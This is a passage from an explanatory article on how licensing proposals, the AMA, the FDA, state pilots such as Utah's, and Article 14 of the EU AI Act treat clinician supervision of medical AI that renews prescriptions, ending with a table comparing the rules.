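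Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing framework for AI in JAMA in May 2026. Under a licence, regulators decide beforehand what the AI may do, and a clinician no longer has to approve each decision within those limits. Wachter and Emanuel agreed on licensing, although they disagreed publicly that August about how much doctors contribute beyond diagnosis and treatment.

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has also argued for licensing. He told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, and he thinks AI should first have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. His argument for common standards is strong, because a patient can't be expected to judge whether 250 reviewed cases are enough. But the comparison with doctors has limits. An exam tests only a sample of what a doctor knows. Examiners can assume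 that a doctor who answers hard questions will manage easy ones, but an AI may do well on the hard questions and then fail on something trivial. The threat of losing a licence also wouldn't influence an AI's behaviour, although it would matter a great deal to the company that sells it.

Version 2.1 of the Cicero Institute's model bill, from September 2026, includes a provisional licence and a 90-day deadline. A provisional licence is sensible because some evidence can come only from real use, but 90 days is short. A system that handled 100 cases a day would complete 9,000 in that time. If none contained a serious error, that would rule out a serious error rate above about one in 3,000. That might be enough for acne creams but would not be for blood thinners. A service that handled fewer cases would produce much less evidence. The bill would fit the evidence better if it tied each step to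 the number of cases completed and the harm a mistake could do, rather than to a number of days.

The AMA accepts part of this. Its October 2026 framework lets an AI earn clinical authority through evidence, but not a licence to practise medicine. Since the AMA also wants autonomous tools to work only at the treating physician's direction, evidence could loosen a physician's supervision but not end it. This position is coherent if physicians are kept for accountability, but if they are kept to catch errors, the AMA would need to explain why evidence could justify reducing review but never removing it.

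Michigan law professor W. Nicholson Price II would move much of the oversight from individual clinicians to institutions. The arithmetic above supports this. A doctor who reviews 100 cases a day would take more than a year to see 30,000, while a hospital group could pool that many in weeks.

Price's proposal works best if somebody outside the institution, such as a regulator or an insurer, also sees the figures. A small practice has no data team, so it would have to rely on its supplier or on a larger hospital whose patients may be different. An institution that saves money by using AI also has a reason not to look too hard for errors. The proposal also leaves open who would talk to patients, such as the 82-year-old on a blood thinner.

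### American law

States decide who may practise medicine, and the FDA regulates medical devices, including much medical software. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, according to ABC News, and its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think the system is a device that needs FDA permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised the same question about Nolla in ASCO AI in Oncology and pointed out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

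The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lets the pilots continue, but it doesn't mean the FDA has found the AI safe, and the agency could change its mind.

The FDA has no general objection to AI that works without a clinician, and in 2018 it authorised IDx-DR to check for diabetic eye disease. Generative AI is harder to fit into its process, because one model can do many tasks and the FDA clears devices for particular uses. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observed that the agency had yet to authorise a generative model, but it has since cleared UpDoc's software, in June 2026.

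Federal law also gives companies a reason to keep a clinician involved. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device, provided the professional can independently review the basis for its advice and doesn't have to rely mainly on it. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. A company can sometimes avoid FDA review, then, by putting a doctor between the AI and the patient. The rationale for the exemption is that the doctor will review the advice, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that many doctors don't do this very well. Removing the doctor would subject the AI to more scrutiny, which might protect patients better than a doctor's quick approval.

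Prescribing needs a further change, because federal law requires a prescription to come from a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI count as such a practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. The AI could then prescribe without supervision. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

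An American patient's right to a human prescriber may soon depend on where they live, because states are acting separately. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and Texas and Wyoming have programmes that can waive rules for AI companies, as Utah's does. Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona. The AMA is lobbying against such measures.

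### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. These include medical AI that an outside body must assess before it can be sold as a device. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

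Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it, but it does not require a doctor to approve every decision. It requires human confirmation only for certain identifications from faces and other physical traits, which two people must usually confirm. A hospital that checked a sample of an AI's reports and could switch it off might well comply, though courts have not yet had to decide. Europe already allows software to report some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

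The duty was due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 August 2028. Hospitals have until then to work out what effective oversight means for a system that handles thousands of cases a day. Having a doctor review every case would be the most obvious way to comply, but quite possibly a bad one, because Article 14 requires people who can actually notice and correct mistakes.

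### Which rules let supervision lapse

| Rule or proposal | Must a clinician check each case? | Can evidence end that? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's pilots | At first | Yes, with the state's approval, while the pilot lasts |
| Licensing proposals | Not once the AI has a full licence | Yes |
| AMA policy | In most cases | Evidence can loosen review, but a physician stays in charge |
| Price's proposal | Not necessarily | Yes, if an institution collects it |
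| Cures Act exemption | A professional must be able to review the advice | No, but FDA authorisation offers another route |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Generally not | There is no such duty to end, but oversight of the system is permanent |

Only the AMA's policy comes close to permanently requiring a physician's involvement in ordinary cases, and it is not law. Article 14 is permanent, but a hospital could comply with it while an AI treats most patients without a clinician.

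In most American states, the older licensing laws do the most to keep a human prescriber involved. They were written for people and contain no test that an AI could pass, so better evidence doesn't remove the requirement. Utah has temporarily suspended those laws for a few companies. Even if Doctronic's AI renewed 30,000 prescriptions without a serious error, a doctor would have to sign the next one once the last extension ran out, unless the legislature acted.
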